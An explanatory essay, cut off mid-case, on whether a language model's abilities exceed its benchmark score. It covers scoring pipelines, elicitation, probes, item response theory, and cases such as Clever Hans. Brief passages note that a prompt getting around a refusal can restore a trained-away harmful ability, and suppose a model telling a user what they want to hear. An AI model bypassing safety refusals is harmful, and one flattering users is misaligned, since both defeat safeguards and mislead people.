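# Whether an AI model can be smarter than its benchmark score, and what evidence would show it

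## Benchmark scores, abilities and the problem of circular evidence

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Researchers compare these models mainly using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's benchmark score is the share of questions it answers correctly under one stated procedure. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report the score as if it were the ability, so they count a model that does well on a set of mathematics problems as having mathematical ability.

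Users and researchers often say that a model is smarter than its score, and sometimes they are right. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested one model on the same 1,319 school mathematics problems under different settings and got 0.08% in one run and 93.18% in another. The low-scoring run stopped every answer after eight tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which left almost no room to reach a result. But someone who believes in a model can blame almost any failure on the test, so it matters exactly what the claim means and what evidence would count against it.

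### How a score comes about

The word "model" means only the trained network, which consists of its architecture and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The harness is the software around the model that feeds in the questions, manages memory and tools, and collects the answers.

Take the question "Which metal has the highest melting point?" with the options A titanium, B tungsten, C iron and D mercury. The harness puts it into a prompt, the whole text that the model receives, perhaps with an instruction and a few solved examples in front. The model then computes a number, the logit $z_i$, for every token that could come next. A standard function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

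$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits for the letters A to D are 1, 2, 0 and 0. Among these four letters, B has a probability of about 0.61, A about 0.22, and C and D about 0.08 each. A researcher can stop here and take B as the answer. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) describes experiments that read the four logits at the end of the prompt and analyse the resulting probabilities instead of any written text.

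The other method is to have the model generate text. The harness picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Under greedy decoding, the harness always picks the most probable token. Under sampling, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Another program, the extractor, then picks the final answer out of the text, and the harness compares it with the answer key. With many draws per question, the researcher can either average the marks or count the question as solved if any one of k answers is right (pass@k). Pass@k leaves more room for luck.

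The appropriate scoring method depends partly on the model. A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it has not learned to answer questions in a set format and may continue a quiz question with another quiz question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers therefore more often score base models by the probabilities they assign to the answer options, and compare written answers with the key once models have learned the format in later training.

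The two scoring methods can give very different results. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, one model scored 77.20% when Verma let it write its answer, and 21.10% when Verma read the letter probabilities at the first position after a chat template (the formatting that marks whose turn it is). Blind guessing would give about 25%. The model did not reliably put its answer letter at that position, so the probabilities there were a poor measure of its answer. The gap between the two methods was 12.6 points on a Llama model and 1.6 on a Mistral model, so no fixed correction would work for all models.

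Finally the harness averages. If $m_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score on $n$ questions is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i$. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the whole chain for a model $m$ and a benchmark $b$ as

$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

where $D$ is the set of questions, $P$ the prompt, $I$ the running of the model, $E$ the extraction and marking, and $A$ the averaging. The model enters this formula once, as one input to one step.

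Even a faultless average supports only a modest conclusion. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions that together are sufficient for treating the average as an estimate of how the model would do on new questions of the same kind: the questions are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, violates the first condition. According to the paper, any larger inference needs further assumptions, which the researcher has to state and defend. The claim that a model is smarter than its score is one such inference.

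### Competence and performance

The claim that a model can be smarter than its benchmark score is usually put in terms of a distinction from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". People who know their language well still make false starts and change plan mid-sentence. Performance would directly mirror competence only in an ideal speaker with no limits of memory or attention. Chomsky therefore treated observed behaviour as imperfect evidence about the underlying system of rules, not as the subject matter of linguistics.

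"Knowledge" in this sense may not apply to a network at all. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid the word in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

A benchmark score can overstate or understate ability, just as a student can pass an exam by cheating or fail it from nerves despite knowing the material. One complaint is that language model researchers look almost only for scores that overstate ability. There is good reason to look for them, though. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests with ordering puzzles in which a generator kept the hidden order fixed and varied the sequence of the premises, the names and the wording.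 Even strong models that did reasonably well within a bounded range of complexity failed to show competence across the whole family of puzzles.

In psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, the kind of error that lowers a nervous student's score is called construct-irrelevant difficulty. Messick described it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) as occurring when something unrelated to the ability being tested (the "construct") makes a task harder for some people. His example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, which gives poor readers invalidly low scores. The opposite, construct-irrelevant easiness, occurs when stray clues or already familiar material make a task easier for some people, and contamination helps a model in roughly the same way.

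Messick also warned that people will argue about what counts as irrelevant. A test meant to predict success in a job that requires reading as well as subject knowledge should require both. If a model works out the right number but cannot put it in the required format, marking it wrong understates its ability at arithmetic, but is fair when the test is meant to predict how well it would do a job where another program must read the number. So whether the model is smarter than its score depends on what the score was meant to measure.

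### Three things the claim can mean

Sometimes the claim that a model is smarter than its score means only that the marking missed correct answers. Verma stored one set of a model's answers to the 1,319 mathematics problems and ran three programs on it to extract the final answers for marking. The model scored 90.37% when the program took the last number in each answer and 87.87% when it took the number after a special marker. A looser search for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, partly because it picked up intermediate sums.

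The answer key can be wrong too. Berriche and colleagues flagged suspect questions in cybersecurity benchmarks by looking for disagreement between the key and the majority of models. An automated checker with access to search reviewed 998 of these questions. It confirmed 238 errors in the key and found 653 false alarms, so it usually upheld the key even on suspect questions. Claims of marking error are the easiest to settle, because someone can mark the models' stored answers again. But *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out that without the outputs or the details of how answers were extracted, outsiders can hardly distinguish following the required format from answering correctly.

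A second possibility is that the test conditions blocked an ability, as the eight-token limit did, so the model never produced a right answer to mark. With a 256-token limit, the model in Verma's experiment scored 51.55%, but the limit still cut off 59.2% of its answers. The score levelled out only when almost every answer could finish. Berriche and colleagues found a benchmark whose harness stopped the model at the first line break. One model produced a line break during its preliminary reasoning, so the harness collected empty answers. Letting the model finish and removing its reasoning before extracting the answers raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

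Researchers use "elicitation" to mean any prompting, sampling, training or tooling meant to bring out an ability that a model already has, and they call an ability latent when the ordinary procedure does not show it. To show that an ability is blocked, they have to run the model again with the suspected obstacle removed and no added help with the answer. The second condition is hard to apply because the same change can count as removing an obstacle or as giving help, depending on the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf count a tight limit on computation as an obstacle, and compare it to making a student do in her head a problem that she solves at once with pen and paper. But a teacher who wanted to test mental arithmetic would count the pen and paper as help.

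The order of the solved examples at the start of a prompt can also change a score. Verma changed only the order of five examples, and accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. The order contains no facts about chemistry or law, so the better order doesn't seem to have taught the model the answers. But a researcher who tries many orders and reports the best result has used the test's answer key to choose the prompt.

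The strongest version of the claim is that the model has knowledge that no ordinary output shows, even with fair marking and generous conditions. Evidence for this has to come from something other than the written answer. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write that a base model that cannot respond in the format of a psychological test may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a text). But a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the solution out of the model, and a probe may also find information that the model never uses. To rule out the second problem, a researcher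 has to alter the internal state and see whether the answers change accordingly. Van Duijn and colleagues consider this the strongest kind of evidence, but describe it as scarce.

People easily confuse the claim that a model's score was too low with the claim that the model knows things it never says. A better answer extractor can prove the first claim, but that proof doesn't support the second.

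### The circularity

The claim about hidden knowledge faces a dilemma. If knowing an answer just means giving it under the test procedure, then hidden knowledge is impossible by definition, and the model that scored 0.08% knew almost no arithmetic until someone raised a limit in the software. Few people would accept that conclusion. Messick calls this view of knowledge strict operationism and rejects it. He holds that a test score neither equals nor defines the construct it measures, and is only one indicator, to which researchers may add others.

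The definition would be far too broad if it counted a model as knowing anything that some procedure could make it output, because one such procedure is to write the answer into the prompt.

Suppose instead that knowledge is a state inside the model, which outputs reveal more or less well. A model can then know things its outputs don't show, but failure becomes weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) notes that a prompt that brings out an ability shows that the model has it, but when a prompt fails, another might still succeed. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives a more careful philosophical version, in which failure on some tasks supports the conclusion that a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. The rule is sound, but in practice a determined believer can always propose another obstacle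 to explain a failure. If they count every success as confirmation and blame every failure on the test, their claim fits any result.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text are the natural measure of its competence, and its responses to prompts are performance. Choosing one measure of competence makes it possible to test the claim that a model is smarter than its benchmark score. But the probabilities are also outputs of the network, so one still has to argue that they, more than the answers, should count as knowledge.

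Searching harder for hidden abilities does not obviously help either. Soft prompts, which are inputs that an optimiser tunes directly and that need not correspond to words, should miss fewer abilities than a person typing prompts. But an optimiser strong enough to find almost any ability may also be strong enough to create one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists two related open questions: how to tell a missing ability from one that the evaluator failed to elicit, and how to interpret abilities that appear only under highly optimised elicitation. A rise in accuracy does not show whether the model already had the ability, because teaching and elicitation can both produce one, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes.

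In an invented example, a model named Larch gets the question about the highest melting point, this time without options, and answers "titanium". A researcher asks again, adding the hint that older light bulbs used this metal for the filament, and Larch answers "tungsten". It is unclear whether the model already contained the fact that tungsten has the highest melting point of any metal.

Larch may have stored the fact about melting points and retrieved it with the help of the hint. Or it may have learned what light bulbs contain but not which metal has the highest melting point, and ignored the rest of the question. The output is the same in both cases, so quoting it as proof of hidden knowledge assumes what it was meant to show. The researcher needs a control that applies the same elicitation where the ability is known to be absent. She could give the hinted prompt to a model that has learned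 about light bulbs from texts with every mention of melting points removed. If that model also answers "tungsten", the hint is enough to produce the answer, and Larch's second answer is no evidence that it had stored the fact. She could also ask Larch for the metal with the lowest melting point and attach the same hint, which would now be misleading. If Larch answers "tungsten" again, it is probably just following the hint.

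A message can act as a hint without appearing to be one. If the four options are restored and the harness sends "try again" after a wrong answer, that message rules out one option without giving any information about metals. A model that guesses at random is right on the first attempt with probability 1/4, and right on the second with probability 3/4 × 1/3, which is also 1/4. One retry therefore doubles its expected score to 50%, although its answers use no information about melting points.

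## Four definitions of what a model can do or knows

According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), the usual definition is that a language model knows a fact if it can correctly answer the question about it. If "can answer" just means "answered on the test", this definition rules out any knowledge that the test didn't reveal. The four definitions below all leave room for ability that a score misses, but they differ on which models have it.

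### Success if the model tried

Philosophers have long analysed human abilities by saying that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Harding and Sharadin adapt this analysis to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They think most researchers use a simpler definition, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least some conditions, and they argue that reliable success isn't enough. In their example, Kevin has no ability to detect forgeries, but he sorts a set of Ming vases from fakes without error because he has seen those same vases before, with labels. Similarly, a model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would give the right answer to 23 + 34, but that wouldn't show it can add.

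So they add the condition that the model is trying. A model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, its output is reliably correct across questions when the best explanation of that output is that it was aimed at the task. By "trying" they mean only that this is the best explanation, and they don't claim that the model has a will or intentions.

A researcher can test whether an output was an attempt at addition by changing the input. The output should change when something relevant changes (24 in place of 23) and stay the same when something irrelevant changes ("the sum of" in place of the plus sign). The model told to say 57 fails the first part, because it would also say 57 to 24 + 34. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, because it may give a different number when the question is reworded. Larch, the invented model from the melting-point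 example, fails the first part if it also answers "tungsten" when asked about the lowest melting point. A model that never carries answers 52 to 27 + 35, but this wrong answer is still an attempt at addition, because it depends on the numbers and not on the wording.

To evaluate a model this way, the researcher runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and measures how often the rest are right. Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 addition questions, attempts the other 60 and gets 57 right. Its score is 57%, but 95% of its attempts succeed, and this definition counts the difference as hidden ability. Harding and Sharadin use the distinction between attempting a task and succeeding at it to sort some familiar techniques. Solved examples in the prompt help get the model to attempt the right task. Having the model reason step by step raises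 the success rate of its attempts. Training on human preferences makes a model attempt harmful tasks less often but, for most tasks, doesn't change how often its attempts succeed, so a prompt that gets around the refusal can bring the ability back.

All this requires a boundary between the model and its background conditions. Otherwise someone could attach a calculator, call it a condition, and credit the model with the arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin draw the boundary with their "fixed-point perspective", which says that a feature belongs to the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed across all their evaluations. For a language model, they take the fixed part to be the core function that turns a list of tokens into logits. Evaluators vary the prompt, the sampling method and sometimes even the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so these are conditions. If a filter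 blocked every harmful answer, the product would therefore lose the ability to give such answers, but the model would still have it. Harding and Sharadin would treat a system that chains many model calls in complicated ways as a new model, and they also count a model as new after further training.

They describe the choice of boundary as largely a convention. On that view, if every laboratory began to test its models only with a search engine attached, the search engine would become part of the model. Oddly, the model would then gain abilities without any change to its weights.

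The bigger problem is that the researcher discards outputs that fail the test for trying. A model that cannot add at all may well produce numbers that shift with the wording of the question. Those outputs fail the test, so incompetence looks like lack of effort. A model that adds single digits correctly but answers erratically on anything longer could end up with a perfect record on the outputs that remain. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by requiring the researcher to set the test in advance and by advising caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. But the more outputs the researcher discards, the more the verdict depends on the test and the less on the answers.

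The test also cannot handle every task. Almost any change to a sentence matters for its translation, so there may be no irrelevant changes to make. And if training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, although most people would say the ability was gone. Harding and Sharadin mention a fix from the literature on human abilities, which requires that some action leading to success be practically available. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as the action.

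### An internal state that the model uses

Under another definition, a model knows something if one of its internal states carries the information and the model uses that state to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, develop this idea for beliefs. They look inside the model because its behaviour gives them little evidence. A researcher can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by letting her choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. A model cannot receive the dollar, and it's unclear whether it would care about money. But researchers can read and alter every number in the network, and they have no such access to a brain.

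Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a state should meet to be called a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy. The content a probe decodes from the state should be mostly true on subjects where researchers have good reason to expect the model to be right, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy isn't sufficient, though, because many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on a list of well-known facts. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that were highly accurate on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. It stayed low even when the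 training data included other negated sentences, so the probes had not learned to detect truth.

Coherence requires the state to represent two phrasings of the same claim as having the same truth value, to represent a claim and its negation as having opposite truth values, and to extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". A researcher can check this without knowing any answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's confidence in the two possibilities should add up to 1. But a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" would also pass, because that property is fairly coherent too.

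Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. A direction in the network's activations that marks truth for geography but falsehood for arithmetic fails this test. Finally, use means that the model draws on the state when it produces its output, so the state helps explain what the model does.

On this account, a model has hidden knowledge if it carries and uses a correct state but still gives a wrong answer, perhaps because its training rewarded telling users what they want to hear. A state that never affects any output isn't a belief, even if a probe can read the right answer from it, so hidden knowledge must affect some output other than the benchmark answer. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether models have any states that meet the conditions, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reports that they consider the evidence so far inconclusive.

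Dispositionalists reply that nobody needs to find such a state, because they define belief by what someone is disposed to do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a version from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, which says roughly that someone believes P if she tends to do what would get her what she wants in a world where P and her other beliefs are true. On this view, a woman who wants to stay dry and takes an umbrella believes that it will rain, regardless of what is happening in her neurons. If a model behaves in the corresponding way across enough situations, it has the belief, and failing to find the belief with probes is no evidence against it. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many accounts of belief require no internal representation. They defend their approach on practical grounds, saying that behavioural evidence about language models is poor while researchers have excellent access to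 the models' internals.

The reply works better for people than for benchmark answers. Stalnaker's definition ties beliefs to desires, and it's unclear what a language model wants, if anything. If Larch answers "titanium" to a user who has just praised titanium, it may not believe that tungsten has the highest melting point, or it may believe this but be disposed to agree with the user. Dispositions should also be fairly stable, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* lists unstable outputs among the open problems for ascribing beliefs to models. When the order of the examples in a prompt changes a model's answers, as in Verma's experiment, we still have to decide which order reveals what the model believes.

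### A latent variable behind many tests

Psychologists who test people infer abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers over many questions. They treat the ability as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains the pattern. In the simplest model of item response theory, the standard method for this, a person or a language model has an ability $\theta$, a question has a difficulty $b$ on the same scale, and the probability of a right answer is

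$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. Suppose a researcher has estimated a model's ability as $\theta = 2$ from many earlier tests, then gives it new questions of difficulty $b = 1$. For open questions, the formula predicts a score of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. With four options to choose from, lucky guesses would raise that to about 80%. If the model gets only 50%, it appears to be smarter than its new score.

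Chance cannot explain the gap on a test of 1,000 questions, though it could on a test of ten, where a model with a true success rate of 73% gets five or fewer right about one time in ten. But the formula contains only the difference between $\theta$ and $b$, so a score of 50% shows that this difference is 0 and not 1, but not why. A strict answer format may have held the model back, in which case it has ability that the score doesn't show. The new questions may be harder than the researcher thought, with $b = 2$. Or the earlier tests may have leaked into the training data, so that the model's ability was 1 all along and its old scores were too high.

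To decide between them, the researcher can relax the format and ask the same questions again. She can also check whether other models score lower than predicted on these questions, which would suggest that the difficulty estimate is wrong. And she can estimate $\theta$ again from fresh questions instead of the earlier tests, to see whether it is still 2.

Some tests lower scores by bundling tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that is marked correct only if all ten answers are right. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 35% of these exercises, even though they require only simple addition. Zhou and colleagues propose rating each question for how much it demands of 18 things, including logical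 reasoning, several fields of knowledge and volume, and rating models on the same scales. A model with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. On these scales, a claim that a model is smarter than its score has to name the ability and what else the test demanded.

It is also unclear what a single $\theta$ for all tests would measure. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one statistical component captures about half of the variation in scores across many benchmarks. That component could reflect one deep ability that helps with everything, or many unrelated abilities that developers improved together because customers wanted them all. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the second explanation in a smaller component that distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which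 do well at tasks that require acting in software environments and less well at vision and advanced mathematics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the main factor such methods extract is often a stand-in for model size. If so, "this model should have got 73%" means little more than "models this big usually get 73%", and a model that gets 50% is unusual for its size but not necessarily hiding an ability.

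A latent variable can reveal ability that one test missed. But if the same obstacle affects every test, such as a harness that always cuts answers short, the estimate of $\theta$ will be too low and still consistent with all the scores.

Near the top of the scale, scores stop distinguishing between models. On questions with $b = -3$, a model with $\theta = 2$ should get 99.3% right and a model with $\theta = 4$ should get 99.9%. On a test of 100 of these questions, both will usually make one mistake or none. A perfect score sets no upper limit on $\theta$. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, so researchers consider it essentially solved. It's trivially possible for a model at this ceiling to be smarter than its score, but the score doesn't show how much smarter.

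*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes getting the missing information from transcripts, the full records of how a model solved each problem. The experiment used old data to imitate a saturated benchmark. Questions counted as easy if the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all answered them correctly. A prediction method was given only the new models' correct solutions to the easy questions and had to predict each new model's $\theta$ on the harder ones. Since all the solutions were correct, the scores provided no information for the prediction.

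The best method had another language model compare two transcripts at a time and judge which came from the more capable model. Over 16 new models, its average squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. That baseline is easy to beat because it uses no information about the new model. By domain, the improvement over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

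The method also failed badly once. When the first models trained to reason at length appeared in early 2025, the judges placed their mathematical ability 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. In the simple formula, a shift of 2 units turns an 88% chance of success into 50%. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges removed only about half of the error. So the judges had learned signs of ability from one generation of models that didn't carry over to the next. Still, this is a good way to test a claim of hidden ability, because results on the harder questions can prove the prediction wrong.

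### What becomes easier with access to the model

An interpreter can supply the knowledge he claims to find, as an example from Plato's *Meno* shows. Socrates asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long, which means an area of eight square feet. The boy first suggests doubling the sides, which gives sixteen square feet, and then sides of three feet, which gives nine. Socrates then draws diagonals and leads him through questions until he agrees that the square on the diagonal has an area of eight. Socrates concludes that the boy had the knowledge all along and only needed to recollect it.

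The obvious objection is that Socrates drew the diagonal. The boy could count, followed each step, and saw that his first two answers were wrong, but he produced the solution only after Socrates, who already knew it, had shown it to him. A question can contain its own answer. Stalnaker gives the example of the number 1591. Most people can confirm that it equals 43 × 37, but few can immediately name its prime factors. A researcher who asks "Is it 43 times 37?" and gets a yes has tested whether someone can multiply rather than whether they can find the factors.

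A waterfall is a more extreme example of the problem. Each starting state of the water leads to some final state. Someone could label each starting state with a chess position, and the final state it leads to with the best move in that position. Under this labelling, the waterfall "plays chess" perfectly. Philosophers including Hilary Putnam and John Searle have discussed such arguments, and Searle used them to conclude that a computation has no meaning apart from an observer who interprets it.

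Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, suggests a reply. Someone using the waterfall to play chess would need one program to translate positions into states of the water and another to translate the final states back into moves. To translate correctly, those programs would have to find the good moves themselves. Nobody has proved it, but it seems very likely that any chess program that uses a waterfall could play just as well without it, with about the same time and memory.

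This leads to a definition of knowledge that accounts for the interpreter's work. A model knows something about a task to the extent that a user with limited resources needs less work to do the task with access to the model than without it. The waterfall doesn't know chess, because it saves the user no work. Telling a random guesser to "try again" after a wrong answer doesn't make it knowledgeable either, because the user must already know the right answer to send that message.

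Under this definition, a model can also have knowledge even if it scores zero. Suppose a user wants to know which of four metals has the highest melting point and can compare two samples at a time in a furnace. Without help, she needs three comparisons. Suppose also that a model always answers "titanium", but reliably narrows the choice to titanium and tungsten. It gets no credit on a benchmark, but if the user can rely on the shortlist, she needs only one comparison, which saves her two-thirds of the work.

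An older paper, *Efficiency Theory* (2011), draws a similar distinction between knowledge and information. With knowledge, the answer is immediately available, while information may need an enormous amount of processing to yield the same answer. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so anyone who has the rules has the information, but few people would say that a beginner who has just read them knows how to play perfectly. For the same reason, saying that a model could find an answer "in principle" means little unless the claim includes a limit on time and help.

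Complexity theorists show that one problem is at least as hard as another by translating between them. The translation has to use fewer resources than solving the problem would. Otherwise the translator could solve the problem by itself, and the comparison would show nothing about the other problem. The same rule applies to a probe or an optimised prompt used to interpret a model, because it is also a kind of translator.

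*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) checks a milder kind of help, which is rewording the question. Models answer some questions correctly in one wording and not in another, and the rewording might have given part of the answer away. The paper measures what a new wording $V$ adds to the original question $Q$ about the answer $A$:

$$\Delta I = \log P(A \mid V) - \log P(A \mid Q)$$

A hint like the one about light bulbs should make this number clearly positive. For rewordings with the same meaning, it was centred near zero, both for questions models sometimes answered correctly and for questions they never did. So the successes were probably not due to extra information in the wording, and the paper treats them as evidence of knowledge that the original wording didn't bring out. That conclusion is reasonable for the typical rewording, but a few wordings could still have helped a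 lot even with an average near zero. Each additional wording also gives the model another chance to guess right.

A drawback of this definition is that it makes knowledge relative to the user. A metallurgist saves no work by asking Larch about tungsten, so relative to her it knows nothing about melting points, while a student may learn a lot from the same model. *Efficiency Theory* accepts that knowledge is relative to whoever receives the information. The verdict also depends on what counts as work, since a model may save a user time but no memory, or training examples but no computation. A printed table of melting points makes the task easier too, so on this definition the table knows which metal melts last. People who ask whether a model is smart usually want to know more than whether it is useful.

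## Animals and patients who were said to know more than they showed

Long before language models, people credited animals and patients with abilities that ordinary observation didn't show. Experiments have settled four well-known cases, two in favour of the hidden ability and two against it. In each case, the deciding question was whether the method that brought out the right answers could have supplied them.

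### Rats that learned a maze without food

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik put hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day, another never found any, and a third found food only from day 11 onwards.

Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent Learning* shows how many errors each group of rats made. Errors fell steadily among the rats that found food every day and stayed high among those that never did. Among the rats that first found food on day 11, errors dropped sharply on day 12. By then they did as well as the rats that found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, and Ormrod (2008) adds that they later did better than those rats.

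The late-food rats improved after only one rewarded run. The food was at the end of the maze, so they finished their run on day 11 before finding it. One rewarded run was not enough to teach the route, since the control rats, which had food every day from the start, needed many days to learn it. Most of what the late-food rats knew on day 12 must therefore have come from the ten days without food.

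The drop in errors suggests that the rats already knew something about the turns, because food could make them keener but couldn't tell them which way to go. Running times, which Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots, are weaker evidence because a keen rat may simply run faster. A better objection is that ten days in the maze had made the rats calm, and that calm rats learn faster, but they would still have had to learn almost the whole route in one run. Ormrod also notes that the rats without food improved somewhat even before any reward, which suggests that they were learning about the maze and not just getting used to it.

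Tolman's experiment shows that the rats had learned more in the first ten days than their behaviour revealed at the time. He also concluded that they had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze, but the experiment doesn't establish that, since a rat that had memorised a series of turns would also make few errors.

### The horse that seemed to do arithmetic

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that answered questions by tapping its hoof. Its owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had taught it with methods used in schools, and it appeared to add, read, spell and know the calendar. Fraud was unlikely because Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. Many people concluded that the horse could think, although the commission had not tried to answer that question.

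The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes two kinds of trial, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which nobody present did. To test reading, Pfungst showed the horse cards with numerals that the people couldn't see. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so only Hans could know the sum. The experimenters then repeated each sum, this time knowing both numbers.

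| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

The experimenters mixed tests in which the questioner could see the number with tests in which he couldn't, so a bad mood or tiredness cannot explain the difference in the horse's answers. In one series, the horse tapped 14 for an 8 that von Osten couldn't see, then 8 when he could see it. For a 4, it tapped 8 when the number was hidden from him, then 4 when he could see it.

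Spelling tests showed the same effect letter by letter. Hans spelled by tapping the row and position of each letter in a table, and Pfungst at first knew only where "a" and "s" were. Hans got those two letters right and every other letter wrong. Pfungst then looked up the letters of three new words, and Hans tapped all 32 numbers for them correctly.

Testers had to keep the answer from bystanders as well as the questioner. In a calendar test, Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but the horse's keeper was standing nearby and had worked out the weekdays for those four. When Pfungst chose more distant dates, which the keeper couldn't work out, Hans stopped getting them right.

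To find out how Hans got the answers, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of 56 tests when he could see the questioner, and in 6% of 35 tests when he could not. Since he wore the blinders in both conditions, discomfort could not explain the failures. Stumpf and Pfungst concluded that Hans was reacting to the questioners' tiny, unintentional movements. In the series with von Osten, every wrong answer was too high, as one would expect from a horse that taps until it sees a sign to stop. A test harness that sends "try again" to a language model until the model answers correctly has the same flaw, because it signals when to stop.

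Weaker tests had misled people. Von Osten first supplied smaller blinders, which left it unclear in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans was right in 72% of those tests, but in only 24% of the 25 tests in which he definitely hadn't seen the questioner. Von Osten counted both groups as "not seen", which made it look as if Hans could answer about 53% of questions correctly without any visual help.

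Von Osten also believed Hans could hear questions he asked only in his head, and his own experiments supported this almost perfectly. Hans was wrong in 19 of 20 tests when von Osten blocked the supposed sound, and right in all 28 when he let it through. But when Pfungst repeated the experiments, Hans sometimes answered correctly with the sound blocked, and did just as well when Pfungst didn't even think the question. Von Osten's expectations had probably changed his movements, and these had changed the horse's answers, so his experiments produced the difference he predicted.

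Hans had a remarkable ability to see movements that a circus manager had missed. His correct answers were evidence of that ability, not of arithmetic.

### Typing with a helper's hand

In facilitated communication, a helper steadies the hand or arm of a disabled person who points to letters or types. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia, and Douglas Biklen brought it to the United States. *Facilitated Communication and Children with Disabilities* (Simpson and Myles, 1995) describes claims that people who had never spoken, many of them autistic, typed fluent sentences and did schoolwork at or above their age level. Biklen proposed that they had normal intelligence and understood language, but couldn't control their movements well enough to show it. In the terms used for language models, he was proposing that their competence was intact and something blocked their performance.

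That was a reasonable hypothesis, and at first the helpers had no obvious reason to doubt it. But the evidence came from typing that a literate person was physically guiding.

Wheeler and colleagues tested the method in 1993 at an institution in New York State. SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts* reprints their summary. They chose the 12 people in an autism programme who typed best with support, and nine of their helpers, and asked the typists to name pictures of familiar objects. In one condition, the helper couldn't see the picture. In another, the typist worked without physical support. In a third, the typist and helper each saw only their own picture, and the two pictures were sometimes the same and sometimes different.

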